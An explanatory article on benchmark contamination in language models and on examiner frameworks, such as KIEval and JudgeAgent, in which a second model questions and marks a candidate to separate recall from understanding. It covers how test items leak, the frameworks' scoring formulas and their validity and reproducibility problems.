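# Using a second language model as examiner to test understanding of leaked benchmarks: methods, validity and cost

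## Why does a high score on a leaked benchmark not show understanding?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare AI models. Language models are programs that learn from huge collections of text how to continue a text, which also lets them answer questions. Most benchmarks for them work like a school exam with an answer key. MMLU has thousands of multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic and professional subjects, GSM8K has school mathematics problems, and HumanEval has short programming tasks that are marked automatically by running the code. The score is usually the percentage of items the model gets right.

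Benchmarks influence the direction of AI development and play a growing part in its regulation, according to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Fernandez-Llorca, 2025), which reviewed about 100 studies of their faults. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a survey of 100 chief information officers for whom outside benchmark scores had become a routine factor in choosing a model.

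One known fault of benchmarks is contamination, or leakage. A benchmark has leaked to a model if its questions, its answers or close copies of them were in the model's training data. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) expresses the basic case as an overlap between the training data and the test data, D_train ∩ D_test ≠ ∅. A high score on a leaked benchmark may show only that the model has stored the answers. Several research groups have responded with tests in which a second language model questions the first, follows up on its replies and marks them.

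### How test items get into training data

Benchmarks leak mostly because their makers publish them and developers collect training text from the web. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four common routes. Web crawlers pick up the benchmark's own files. They also pick up blog posts, teaching materials and write-ups of solutions that keep the structure of the original problem. The sample questions and answers that developers use to teach a model to follow instructions may include items that resemble the test. Some practitioners also put the test into the training data on purpose to climb a leaderboard, though the other three routes don't require bad faith.

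Developers can filter word-for-word copies of a benchmark out of training data fairly easily, but much of the leaked material remains. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes models whose developers screened training data for direct copies, paraphrases and "answer leakage", where solving a training problem yields the benchmark's answer, for instance because the benchmark question is a special case of that problem. A paraphrase or a more general problem may not share a single sentence with the test. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) notes that fragments of solutions, records of discussions and synthetic text can also remain after exact copies are removed.

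Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) argue in *Benchmark Contamination* that keeping a test set private prevents only the most direct form of contamination. If somebody writes a confidential genomics test from case reports published on the web, a model can retrieve the right association without having seen the question. Similarly, a model can recall the answer to a prediction question if its training data already include the outcome. The three authors also count as contamination new questions built on a template so familiar that the model can skip the reasoning, which stretches the term rather far. By their own account, this last type changes what the score measures and leaves no sign of inflation.

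The effect of a leak also depends on when it happens in training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Leaks at this stage are typically accidental, caused by imperfect filtering, and may include the question without the answer. Fine-tuning comes later, is much shorter, and uses selected examples, often pairs of questions and answers, so a leak can put the question and its correct answer together in the format of the test. Cheng and colleagues think that direct fine-tuning on a benchmark is relatively uncommon in industry. Academic researchers do it deliberately to produce contaminated models for controlled experiments. According to work by Kocyigit and others, summarised in the survey, an early leak raises scores sharply but its effect fades as training continues, a late leak leaves a larger gap, and bigger models gain more from a leak than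 smaller ones.

Recent evidence suggests that pre-training leaks can be serious. Qin, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, gave four public base models, meaning models fresh from pre-training, a few solved examples and one test question, and let them keep writing past the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base produced the test's next questions in their original order, with the options and correct answers. On one programming task, it also reproduced the typo "examble". The amount reproduced varied widely between models and benchmarks, but for some model-benchmark pairs, the model reproduced most of the test.

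### The right letter without the reason

Here is an invented item of the kind that fills multiple-choice benchmarks:

> A 30-gram ice cube floats in a glass of fresh water that is full to the brim. What happens as the ice melts?
> (A) Water spills over. (B) The level stays the same. (C) The level falls. (D) It depends on the shape of the cube.

The answer is B. A floating cube pushes aside its own weight in water, here 30 grams or 30 millilitres. The cube melts into 30 millilitres of water, which exactly fills the space the submerged part took up.

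A model that met this item in training can produce the letter B without using any of that physics, by continuing a familiar text. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives an example from GSM8K. A model that receives only the words "Jerica is" and continues with "twice Louis' age" has very likely memorized the question. If asked why the water level stays the same, a model that has memorized the ice question may wrongly reply that the cube is too small to make a difference.

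The answer changes to A if the glass instead contains strong brine, which weighs 1.2 grams per millilitre. The 30-gram cube then pushes aside only 25 millilitres of brine but still melts into 30 millilitres of water, so five millilitres run over the edge. A model that works from recall will tend to repeat B, because nearly every word of the question matches the one it stored.

The brine question is the better test of the two because explanations leak as well as answers. When Qin and colleagues let ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base continue generating text after a GSM8K problem, it produced the following problems with their worked solutions. A model trained on the right textbook page could likewise recite the passage about displaced water. Reciting an answer to the brine version is harder unless that version is also in the training data, which it may be because the floating-ice puzzle is so old.

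Recall means producing a benchmark answer stored during training without being able to use the knowledge behind it. Understanding, in the working sense the examiner frameworks need, means being able to explain, apply and extend that knowledge when answering questions the model has not seen. Whether this ability should be called understanding, and whether any scores measure it, are separate disputes.

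Real training runs can produce gains nearly as narrow as the one in the ice example. Spiesberger (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, fine-tuned models on reworded duplicates of benchmark items. Accuracy rose by up to 22 percentage points on items from the same benchmark that the models had not trained on, but most of the gain disappeared on different benchmarks that test similar concepts. Training on texts that resembled the items without duplicating their meaning brought no such gain, so extra practice in the general topic does not explain the result. The models seem to have learned something about that particular benchmark that was of little use elsewhere. This is not quite recall, since the improved items were new to them.

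### The case of SWE-bench Verified

In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that passed a review by human experts. In each task, a model receives a real problem report from an open-source Python project and must change the code to fix the problem. Tests that the model cannot see then check whether the change works. The score became a standard part of announcements of new models.

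OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores on 23 February 2026 and advised other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives leakage as one of two reasons. To test for leakage, OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task's description, human-written fix and tests. GPT-5 then had 15 turns to draw stored details of the task out of three other models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview). All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem text for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash needed little more than a task's ID to produce the corrected line of code and the line numbers of the change.

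The other reason was faulty tests. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently and found material faults in 59.4% of them. For example, some tests reject a correct fix because it lacks a function name that the task never mentions.

These two problems make each other worse, because recall helps most when a test checks for details that the task description leaves out. One task has tests that require a parameter called `edit_only`, although the description does not explicitly ask for it. GPT-5.2's written reasoning on this task includes a detail from the published release notes, that such a parameter arrived in about version 4.1 of the software. A capable programmer with only the task description would probably fail, but a model with the release notes in its training data can pass.

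It is still unknown how much of the best score at the time, 80.9%, came from recall. OpenAI showed that stored solutions exist and that they help, but did not measure how much. Ganhotra objects that OpenAI also released no task-by-task labels, which would have let outsiders try to measure it. OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026 because of faulty tasks, not leakage. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the successor's tasks were broken.

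### What the discovery of a leak leaves open

Angulo and colleagues compare a leaked benchmark to an exam on which two students both score 92%, one by reasoning and the other with prior access to the answer key. Nobody can tell them apart by the score. A third student might have seen the key but would have scored 92% without it. Proof that the key leaked does not distinguish this student from one who learned only the key.

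A model, too, may be able to work out an answer it has stored, and Cheng and colleagues describe cases in which training and test data overlap but the score does not rise. Qin and colleagues tried to correct for leaks by marking every leaked item as wrong, which lowers ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base's GSM8K score from 91.21% to 17.21%. They call the adjusted figure conservative, and it is, because a model that could do the mathematics would lose just as many points if it had also stored the problems. The model's real ability on such problems probably lies somewhere between the two figures, which are 74 points apart. Detecting more leaks would only widen this range, and narrowing it requires asking the model something other than the benchmark questions.

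### From answer key to examiner

There are broadly three ways to put the ice question to a model. The model under test is the candidate.

The first kind of test uses fixed questions with an answer key. Marking only requires comparing the candidate's letter with the key, so it costs almost nothing. But someone who sees only the letter cannot tell whether the candidate understood the physics or recited a memorized answer.

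In LLM-as-a-judge, a large language model (LLM) replaces the answer key and marks written explanations. The candidate has to explain why the level stays the same, which would catch the reply about the cube being too small. But the questions are still fixed, so a candidate that has memorized a good explanation along with the answer still does well. Cheng and colleagues' claim that LLM-as-a-judge eliminates the risk of contamination therefore seems too strong. *KIEval* (2024), an early examiner framework, found in experiments that both fixed tests and existing tests with LLM marking were susceptible to leaks.

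An examiner, which is an external model or set of models that asks questions and marks the replies, also changes the questions. It starts from a seed question, taken from an existing benchmark, and bases each later question on the candidate's last reply. One question and one reply make a round. The interactor, a term from *KIEval*, writes the questions, and the evaluator marks the replies. After the candidate answers B, the interactor might ask why, then ask about brine, then about a cube with a pebble frozen into it (the level falls). The evaluator can mark the accuracy of each reply separately from its logic. In *LLM-as-an-Interviewer* (2025), the examiner also gives the candidate feedback, so the result covers both the quality of its first answer and how well it adapts to correction.

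Reliability is how far a test's scores stay the same when the run, the evaluator or the human marker changes. Validity is how far the scores measure what people say they measure, in this case understanding. A leaked multiple-choice test can be very reliable, because a model that has memorized the answer key will score close to 100% every time, but those scores are valid only as a measure of memorization.

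Using a model as examiner is meant to improve validity, but it puts reliability at risk because conversations can differ between runs and the model can make mistakes in marking. Veuthey, Majid and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *MEQA*, a scheme for grading benchmarks. A benchmark scores well on robustness against memorisation if it generates fresh questions, while its reliability score depends on factors such as repeated runs and confidence intervals. Most of the cybersecurity benchmarks they graded did poorly on reliability. An examiner that improvises its questions adds further sources of variation that must be controlled.

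## How does one model examine another, step by step?

Zhuohao Yu and colleagues, of Peking University, Microsoft Research and Westlake University, designed *KIEval* as an interview between language models. An examination runs as follows:

1. A program draws seed questions at random from an existing benchmark.
2. The examiner answers them, and the program keeps only those it gets right.
3. The candidate answers a seed question.
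4. The interactor reads the seed question and the candidate's answer, and writes a first question.
5. The candidate replies.
6. The evaluator marks the reply and decides whether the conversation can go on.
7. The interactor writes the next question, based on the conversation so far.

Steps 5 to 7 repeat for up to five rounds, and then a new conversation starts with the next seed question. After the last conversation, the program combines the marks into scores.

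### Choosing the seed questions

Yu and colleagues' experiments used 200 questions from each of five multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge (both school science questions), C-Eval (Chinese exam questions), and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. A seed question should require knowledge of a particular subject, so that the interactor can ask deeper questions about it. HellaSwag fits that requirement rather poorly because it mostly tests common sense. A November 2023 version of GPT-4 served as both interactor and evaluator, with separate instructions for each role.

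Step 2 filters the seed questions because the evaluator has no answer key for most of the questions it marks, which the interactor makes up during the conversation. In the published algorithm, the evaluator works from the conversation and its own earlier marks, so its marks can only be as good as its knowledge of the subject. Dropping the seed questions that the examiner gets wrong removes the topics where that knowledge is visibly missing. It probably also removes many questions with a faulty answer key, since a competent examiner will tend to disagree with the key.

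But the filter checks the examiner just as a benchmark checks a candidate, by the letter it picks. Suppose the examiner knows the answers to 80% of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest. Then 85% of the questions will pass the filter, and about 6% of those will be lucky guesses. The benchmark may also have leaked to the examiner, which could then answer questions correctly on subjects it doesn't understand at all. Even an examiner that understands the seed question can make a mistake on a follow-up.

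The filter also means that a candidate's *KIEval* score and its benchmark accuracy cover different questions. Yu and colleagues calculated accuracy on whole test sets but started conversations only from questions that GPT-4 could answer, which are probably easier than average. A gap between the two scores therefore comes partly from the difference in questions.

### What the interactor asks

The candidate first answers the seed question in the usual way. The interactor uses this answer, the seed question and the correct answer to write the first question of the conversation. Only the candidate's replies to the interactor are scored, so memorizing that the answer is B earns it no marks directly.

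*KIEval* gives the interactor about a paragraph of instructions. The interactor should challenge the candidate's assumptions rather than merely ask it to explain its choice. It should skip greetings, ask only a few questions at a time and stay under 200 words. It should also remain neutral, neither commenting on the replies nor teaching, because a hint in one round would let the candidate earn marks in the next for something it had just learned from the interactor.

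A more questionable instruction is that the interactor should assume the candidate's answer is probably wrong, whatever it was. This presumably keeps the interactor from accepting errors out of politeness, as language models tend to do. But the interactor then treats correct answers with the same suspicion, and a candidate that gives one up under pressure loses marks. The score will then reflect how firmly a model holds its position as well as what it knows.

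The candidate gets a much shorter instruction, to answer helpfully, accurately and concisely in fewer than 200 words. It must be able to hold a conversation, which rules out base models such as the one that reproduced benchmark questions when Qin and colleagues tested it. Yu and colleagues get around this by fine-tuning each base model on the same sample conversations before examining it. They assume that identical training makes the comparison fair, but one base model may well gain more from it than another.

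### Marks and early stopping

After each reply, the evaluator gives a whole-number mark from 1 (poor) to 4 (strong) on each of five dimensions:

- accuracy, meaning whether the reply is factually correct
- logic, meaning whether its conclusions follow from sound reasoning
- relevance, meaning whether it stays on the topic and within the role of an assistant
- coherence, meaning whether it fits the conversation and the candidate's earlier statements
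- conciseness, meaning whether it is brief and clear

A four-point scale has no middle, so the evaluator must rate every reply above or below average. It writes a short comment before each mark. Because a language model produces text in order, the comment can influence the mark, and a human reader can check whether the two agree. The instructions also tell the evaluator to mark each dimension independently, so that a low mark on one doesn't lower another.

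The evaluator then gives an overall score on the same scale, based on the whole conversation rather than an average of the other five scores. On ARC-Easy, for example, MPT-7B, a small open model from 2023, scored 63.9 out of 100 for accuracy, 64.1 for logic, 84.9 for relevance, 71.5 for coherence and 81.8 for conciseness. These average 73.2, but its overall score was 68.4. GPT-4 seems to have given accuracy and logic more weight than the rest, though it had no instructions to do so.

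The evaluator can also end the conversation early on any of five grounds listed in its instructions: the candidate has left the topic, sent an empty reply, broken a rule, repeated itself or stepped out of its role, for instance by starting to interview the interactor. Yu and colleagues' description of the method adds made-up content to this list and leaves out repetition and broken rules. The evaluator works from the instructions, which have no separate entry for made-up content, so a candidate that invents facts fluently may last all five rounds and only get low marks for accuracy.

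In the published algorithm for *KIEval*, the evaluator marks the reply that triggers an early stop before ending the conversation, so at least that reply is recorded. Early stops were common enough to shorten the average conversation, which lasted 4.97 rounds for GPT-3.5 on ARC-Easy but only 3.52 for MPT-7B on C-Eval.

### One ice cube, two candidates

The question about the ice cube in a full glass of fresh water can serve as a seed. Suppose two candidates both answer correctly that the water level stays the same. One has stored the question and a textbook explanation, while the other can apply the physics. The conversations below are invented and stop after three rounds.

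Both candidates gave the same answer, so both get the same first question: why doesn't the part of the ice cube above the surface raise the water level when it melts? The recalling candidate replies that a floating body displaces its own weight of water, so the level does not change. This is correct and could have come from a textbook. The understanding candidate works through the volumes and adds that the result depends on the glass holding fresh water. The evaluator has little reason so far to prefer either.

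In the second round, the interactor asks each candidate about the same cube in the brine from the earlier example. The candidate that understands the problem calculates that the cube now displaces only 25 millilitres, so the glass overflows. The one that recalls the answer replies that the level stays the same, because a floating body displaces its own weight. This reply is wrong, but it is short, on topic and consistent with the candidate's earlier answer, so the evaluator gives it 1 for accuracy and 4 for coherence.

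The two conversations now diverge. The interactor asks the recalling candidate how many millilitres of brine the cube pushes aside and how many of water it melts into, without mentioning the candidate's mistake. A candidate that had only been careless could correct itself here, but this one answers 30 to both and repeats its principle.

The candidate that understands gets a harder problem. The cube again floats in fresh water, but a pebble weighing three grams, with a volume of one millilitre, is frozen into it. The candidate answers that the level will fall when the ice melts. It explains that the pebble displaces its own weight in water, three millilitres, while it floats with the ice, but only its own volume once it lies on the bottom. The candidate then does not subtract that volume, and gives the drop as three millilitres instead of two. The evaluator takes a point off for accuracy and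 leaves the mark for logic unchanged.

| Candidate and round | Accuracy | Logic | Relevance | Coherence | Conciseness | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recalling, round 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Recalling, round 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Recalling, round 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Understanding, round 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Understanding, round 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
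| Understanding, round 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Nearly all of the difference is in accuracy and logic. The recalling candidate does better on conciseness, because a memorized sentence is shorter than a calculation.

### From marks to a score

*KIEval* combines the rounds with a weighted average:

score = (s₁w₁ + s₂w₂ + … + sₙwₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ), with wᵢ = exp(−i/n)

Here sᵢ is the candidate's score in round i, wᵢ is that round's weight, and n is the number of rounds. The program does this separately for each dimension and for the overall mark.

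With five rounds, the weights are about 0.82, 0.67, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.37. A candidate that starts well and then fades might score 1, 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0.33. Dividing the weighted sum, about 2.127, by the sum of the weights, 2.855, gives a score of about 0.75, compared with a plain mean of 0.67. A candidate that improves under questioning, with the same five scores in the opposite order, gets only 0.59.

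The later rounds usually go deepest but count least. With five rounds, the first two carry 52% of the weight and the last two 29%, and the first round counts about 2.2 times as much as the last. That ratio never exceeds e (about 2.7), however long the conversation.

Giving the first question extra weight is an odd choice for a test meant to expose recall, because that question stays closest to the seed and a memorized explanation is most likely to fit it. In the ice example, the recalling candidate's accuracy marks of 4, 1 and 1 become 1, 0 and 0 if the lowest mark counts as zero. Their plain mean is 0.33, but the formula gives 0.45.

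Giving later rounds less weight makes some sense because later questions build on earlier replies. One early misunderstanding can spoil every round after it, and the lighter weights reduce the effect on the candidate's score. Yu and colleagues don't make this argument, saying only that they wanted to emphasize early turns. They found that the weighted score agreed better with human markers than a plain mean did. Evaluators looking for recall would still do better to publish the mark for each round, which makes a drop after the first question easy to see.

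Two steps between the marks and the score remain unclear. One is how marks from 1 to 4 become a score with a maximum of 1. Yu and colleagues state that 1.0 is a perfect conversation but do not explain the conversion, and neither does the front page of *KIEval*'s code repository. The worked example above subtracts 1 from each mark and divides by 3, so marks of 4, 4, 3, 2 and 2 give 0.75. Dividing each mark by 4 would be just as natural and give 0.81. Candidates with complete conversations would rank the same either way, but a candidate with the lowest mark in every round would score 0 under the first rule and 0.25 under the second.

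Yu and colleagues also don't explain how they score rounds lost to early stopping. Suppose that the ice conversation had a limit of five rounds, and that the evaluator stopped the recalling candidate after the third for repeating itself. If the program averages only the three completed rounds, the candidate scores 0.45 for accuracy and 1.00 for relevance. If it keeps the five-round weights and counts the missing rounds as zero, those scores fall to 0.29 and 0.71. Under the first rule, an early stop can even help a weak candidate by sparing it the hardest questions. Anyone who wants to reproduce the published scores would have to look in the code for both this scoring rule and the earlier unexplained one.

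A smaller discrepancy in the published formula is that the list of scores starts at s₀ while the sum starts at i = 1. This is probably a numbering slip, and it doesn't affect the result as long as the program includes every round, because counting the rounds from 0 to 4 instead of from 1 to 5 multiplies every weight by the same factor, which cancels out.

### Marking the same conversation twice

The interactor and the evaluator are separate mainly so that several evaluators can mark the same conversation. Yu and colleagues suggest using different evaluators, or running the same one several times with different random seeds, and combining the results by vote. If one model both asked the questions and marked the answers, replacing it would change the questions as well as the marking, so nobody could tell whether a lower score came from harder questions or stricter marking.

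The separation isn't complete, because the evaluator also decides when to stop. If GPT-4 ends a conversation after the second round, a second evaluator can't mark the other three, even if it would have let the candidate continue. Running every conversation to its full length and applying the stopping rule afterwards would fix this, though some rounds would be pointless. Using one model for both roles, as the original experiments did, has another drawback. If GPT-4 is wrong about how brine behaves, it may base a question on that error and then use the same error to mark the reply.

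*KIEval* also tries to make the conversation repeatable by fixing two settings, the temperature and the seed. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, or piece of a word, and then picks one. The temperature controls how often it picks something other than the most probable option, and at zero it should always pick the most probable one. The seed (a number, unrelated to the seed question) sets the starting point for the computer's random choices, so the same seed should produce the same choices again. It also determines which benchmark questions the program draws. Yu and colleagues fix the seed and switch off random sampling for all three roles, and they write that this guarantees identical responses in every run.

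OpenAI promised only "(mostly) consistent outputs" when it introduced the seed setting for the same version of GPT-4 in *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023). It warned that replies could occasionally differ even when the seed and all other settings matched.

Later work has confirmed the problem for language models in general. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that replies from models reached through a company's interface still vary at a temperature of zero. One cause is rounding. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* varied the number of requests processed together and the number and type of graphics chips. Each change could alter the replies significantly, even when the model always took the most probable word. The effect was largest in reasoning models, which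 write long chains of thought before they answer, because a tiny difference near the beginning can change everything after it.

An examination probably magnifies such differences, because one changed word can alter the interactor's next question, the reply to it and the rounds that follow, whereas on a fixed test it affects only one answer.

Repeating the original procedure with models from late 2026 would be even harder. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for its older interface, says that the available settings differ between models, particularly for newer reasoning models. In the OpenAI forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user points out that the older interface now marks the seed setting as outdated and that the newer one doesn't have it. Yu and colleagues also mention running the evaluator on one's own machines, which at least lets researchers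 keep the hardware and the number of simultaneous requests constant. Otherwise, they can save every conversation so that others can mark it again, and run the whole examination several times to see how much the scores vary.

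## In what other ways can an examiner build its questions?

*KIEval* asks the candidate the leaked question unchanged, so only the conversation afterwards can expose recall. Other frameworks rewrite the question before the candidate sees it, look up related texts, or write a whole new test in advance. Some of the latest don't start from a benchmark question.

### Rewriting the question and giving hints

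The examiner in *LLM-as-an-Interviewer*, by Eunsu Kim and colleagues, works in four steps:

1. It rewrites the seed question.
2. The candidate answers, and the examiner marks the answer with a reference solution at hand.
3. If the answer is wrong, the examiner gives a hint and the candidate tries again, up to a fixed number of times.
4. The examiner asks a follow-up question.

For MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, the examiner replaces a number with an unknown or a vague word and leaves the rest of the problem unchanged. One seed question asks how much flour two five-pound cakes need if a two-pound cake needs 1.5 cups. In the new version, the two-pound cake needs y cups, so the answer changes from 7.5 to 5y and a memorized 7.5 would be wrong. This works only if the answer depends on the number. If the 30-gram ice cube became an m-gram one, the water level would still not change,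 and a candidate that had memorized the answer would still be right.

For DepthQA, a set of open questions about science and mathematics, the examiner writes a different question that the old reference solution also answers. For example, a question about the properties of straight lines becomes one about parallel and perpendicular lines, because the solution covers both. The examiner can therefore always mark answers against the reference solution. But if the solution leaked together with the question, the candidate can recite the relevant part of it.

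The hints in step 3 are the main difference from *KIEval*, which forbids the interactor to teach. Kim and colleagues think a model's ability to use feedback is worth measuring, since people often correct a model and ask it to try again. The examiner sees the correct answer while it writes a hint but is told not to reveal it. Each hint is supposed to be more specific than the last.

Score@n is the candidate's performance at the n-th attempt, after n − 1 rounds of feedback and revision, so only Score@1 measures performance without help. On mathematics problems, it amounts to the share of questions the candidate has solved within n attempts. If a candidate solves four problems out of ten at the first attempt, two more after one hint and another after a second hint, its scores are 0.4 at @1, 0.6 at @2 and 0.7 at @3. On MATH, GPT-4o rose from 44.4% at the first attempt to 63.6% at the third, and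 the much weaker GPT-3.5 rose from 8.2% to 34.6%. Part of these gains may come from the extra attempts rather than the hints, which could be checked by letting the candidate retry without hints.

GPT-4o scored 55.3% on the original questions with ordinary LLM-as-a-judge marking, and 44.4% on the rewritten problems with the examiner. Recall of the original questions may not explain the whole 11-point drop, because the rewritten problems ask for a formula instead of a number, which may be harder in itself. The examiner also checks the working, and GPT-3.5, for example, reached the right answer by faulty steps in 3% of the problems.

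The follow-up question depends on how the candidate did. After a correct answer in mathematics, the examiner asks about the reasoning, and its instructions give the purpose as finding out whether the candidate understands its solution or memorized it. After a failure it asks about the concept or the misreading behind the error. On DepthQA it asks about facts the answer left out. (The published pseudocode moves on to the next seed question after a correct answer, which would skip the follow-up, but the instructions and the results both include it.)

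Kim and colleagues report accuracy on follow-up questions separately for seed questions that the candidate solved and ones that it failed. On MATH, GPT-4o's follow-up accuracy was 99% for the seed questions it solved and 17% for those it failed. If a candidate solved seed questions by recall, its follow-up accuracy on them should be low, which an overall average could hide. The examination ends with a report of the scores, the frequency of each type of error and a written summary of the candidate's strengths and weaknesses.

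### Following a graph to related texts

Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeAgent*, argue that an examiner working only from its own knowledge tends to stay close to a single question. They therefore give it the benchmark's reference texts. A program cuts these texts into chunks of a few sentences or a paragraph, and GPT-4.1 lists the entities in each chunk, such as diseases and organs. Each entity becomes a node in a graph, and two entities are neighbours if they occur in the same chunk or the same document.

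An examination starts with a batch of three seed questions. The program picks an entity from them, finds the closest match in the graph and takes a chunk of text about it. Then it moves to one of the five most similar neighbours, takes another chunk, and continues for a set number of steps. GPT-4.1 uses the collected text to write a question and a short answer, which serves as the answer key. Each batch gets up to three such questions, one per round.

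In one example, a small model, GLM4-Flash, failed a question about a patient with a closed abdominal injury. The question came from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing questions. The graph linked that injury and peritonitis to splenic rupture and duodenal injury. GLM4-Flash then failed every new question that included both duodenal injury and closed abdominal injury, which located the gap in its knowledge fairly precisely.

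In the published algorithm, a new question depends on the seed questions, the graph and a difficulty level. The candidate's replies change only the difficulty, so they have less influence than the comparison with an interview suggests. An easy question asks for a detail from the text, a medium one requires some understanding of a concept, and a hard one requires several steps of analysis.

The rule for choosing the level uses a running average:

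average = (1 × easy + 1.5 × medium + 2 × hard) / all questions asked so far

"Easy", "medium" and "hard" here stand for the number of correct answers at each level. The next question is easy if the average is at most 0.5, medium if it is above 0.5 but no more than 1, and hard if it is above 1. Seed questions without a difficulty label count as medium.

A candidate that answers two of three unlabelled seed questions correctly has an average of 3/3 = 1, so it gets a medium question. A correct answer raises the average to 4.5/4 = 1.125, so the next question is hard. If the candidate fails that one, the average drops to 4.5/5 = 0.9 and the last question is medium.

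Shi and colleagues derive the numbers from a few principles, such as that an easy and a hard question together should count as much as two medium ones. The thresholds are one third and two thirds of the 1.5 points for a medium question. Applied to unlabelled questions, the rule therefore gives easy questions to a candidate with at most a third right and hard ones to a candidate with more than two thirds right. The principles don't fully determine the numbers, and Shi and colleagues chose the gain of 1 for an easy question "for convenience".

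A leak distorts this rule because the seed answers stay in the average. A candidate that recalls all three seed answers but fails all three new questions ends with 4.5/6 = 0.75. Another candidate that solves one seed question, then an easy new question and a medium one, but fails the last, ends with only 4/6, or about 0.67, despite answering two more new questions. The algorithm's overall score is the same kind of average, so anyone who suspects a leak should count only the new questions, as Shi and colleagues do when they test *JudgeAgent* on leaks they planted.

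### Does better performance after advice validate the examiner?

Shi and colleagues' main test of *JudgeAgent* was of its advice. After each batch, GPT-4.1 reads the questions, the correct answers and the candidate's answers, then describes the candidate's weaknesses and writes suggestions. The candidate answers the same seed questions again, this time with the suggestions provided. Shi and colleagues reason that accuracy should rise if the diagnosis was right.

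It did rise for all four candidates. On MedQA, GPT-4.1 as candidate went from 84.97% to 92.44%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 91.04% to 94.60%. Very few answers changed from right to wrong: for GPT-4.1, 7.65% of all questions went from wrong to right and 0.18% the other way. For three of the models, Shi and colleagues also tried advice based on the seed answers alone, with no new questions:

| Candidate on MedQA | No advice | Advice from seed answers only | Advice from the full examination |
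| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM4-Flash | 80.09% | 86.50% | 92.82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.97% | 89.81% | 92.44% |
| Qwen3 | 91.71% | 93.01% | 96.38% |

The new questions do seem to help. But GPT-4.1 made about two thirds of its gain, 4.84 points out of 7.47, without them.

None of this shows that *JudgeAgent* can separate recall from understanding. Accuracy can rise only through questions that the candidate first got wrong, whereas the answers it recalled are among those it got right. A model that had memorized all of MedQA and a model that had mastered the medicine would both score close to 100% before and after the advice.

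The retest is weak even as a test of the diagnosis, because the adviser's instructions include the correct answers. They also call for suggestions that ensure the candidate "can answer correctly for the same questions". According to Shi and colleagues, the suggestions do not directly provide the correct answer, but the printed instructions do not forbid this, and a strong hint would be enough. The result for GPT-4.1 supports this concern, because GPT-4.1 was both candidate and adviser. It presumably had the same medical knowledge in both roles, but as adviser it also had the correct answers and a record of the candidate's mistakes.

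To address the objection that the advice might give away answers, Shi and colleagues also gave candidates suggestions written for different MedQA questions that share an entity with the one at hand. GPT-4.1 still gained 5.57 points, compared with 6.88 from advice on the question itself, and GLM4-Flash gained 7.13 compared with 9.07. These gains are much better evidence that the advice contains useful medicine and not just disguised answers. They still provide no evidence about recall, because no candidate in the comparison was known to have memorized the test.

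An examiner's help can also affect the results of oral exams for people. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), from the University of Illinois, describes a system that examines students in a text chat. A hidden evaluator has access to the goals and the marking scheme, while the interviewer that talks to the student receives only guidance on the next question and so has less to give away. After reviewing transcripts, the developers also saw a need to ensure that students got marks only for ideas they had contributed, not for the interviewer's. *JudgeAgent*'s retest has no such safeguard, because a correct second answer counts in full whatever the advice contained.

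### Writing the whole test in advance

An examiner can also write all its questions before the examination. Every candidate then gets the same questions, and marking needs only an answer key. This removes two of the sources of variation that make *KIEval* hard to repeat. But the examiner cannot react to a suspicious answer, and the new test can leak too once somebody publishes it.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Evaluation of Large Language Models by Meta Probing Agents*, stay closest to the original test. They rewrite its questions by five principles:

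- reword the question
- reword the answer options
- shuffle the options
- add background that is related to the topic but doesn't help
- add another option that is plausible but wrong

The question about the ice cube might look like this after all five:

> On a hot day, a waiter fills a glass to the rim with fresh water. A single 30-gram piece of ice floats in it. What has happened to the surface of the water once the ice has melted?
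> (A) It has dropped. (B) Some water has run over the rim. (C) It depends on the shape of the ice. (D) It is where it was before. (E) It has risen and then dropped back.

The answer is now D, so a candidate that stored only the letter B will fail, but one that stored the sentence "the level stays the same" will probably pass. Zhu and colleagues kept the substance of each question because they could not guarantee correct answers to completely new problems. Their method therefore cannot produce the question about brine.

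Shuffling needs only a few lines of ordinary code. For the other four principles, one language model (the probing agent) writes the new version, and another (the judge agent) compares it with the original and returns yes or no. After a no, the probing agent tries again. For a reworded question, the judge checks whether both versions assess the same concept or area of knowledge, which is a looser condition than having the same answer. If the probing agent replaced fresh water with brine by mistake, both versions would still be about buoyancy, so the judge could reasonably approve the new one and leave the test with a wrong answer key.

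Zhu and colleagues assign the principles to three abilities. Rewording and shuffling test language understanding, the irrelevant background tests problem solving, and the extra option tests domain knowledge. Users can apply the principles separately or together. Distracting background and a fifth option also make a question harder for a model that was never trained on the benchmark, so a lower score on the new version does not prove a leak.

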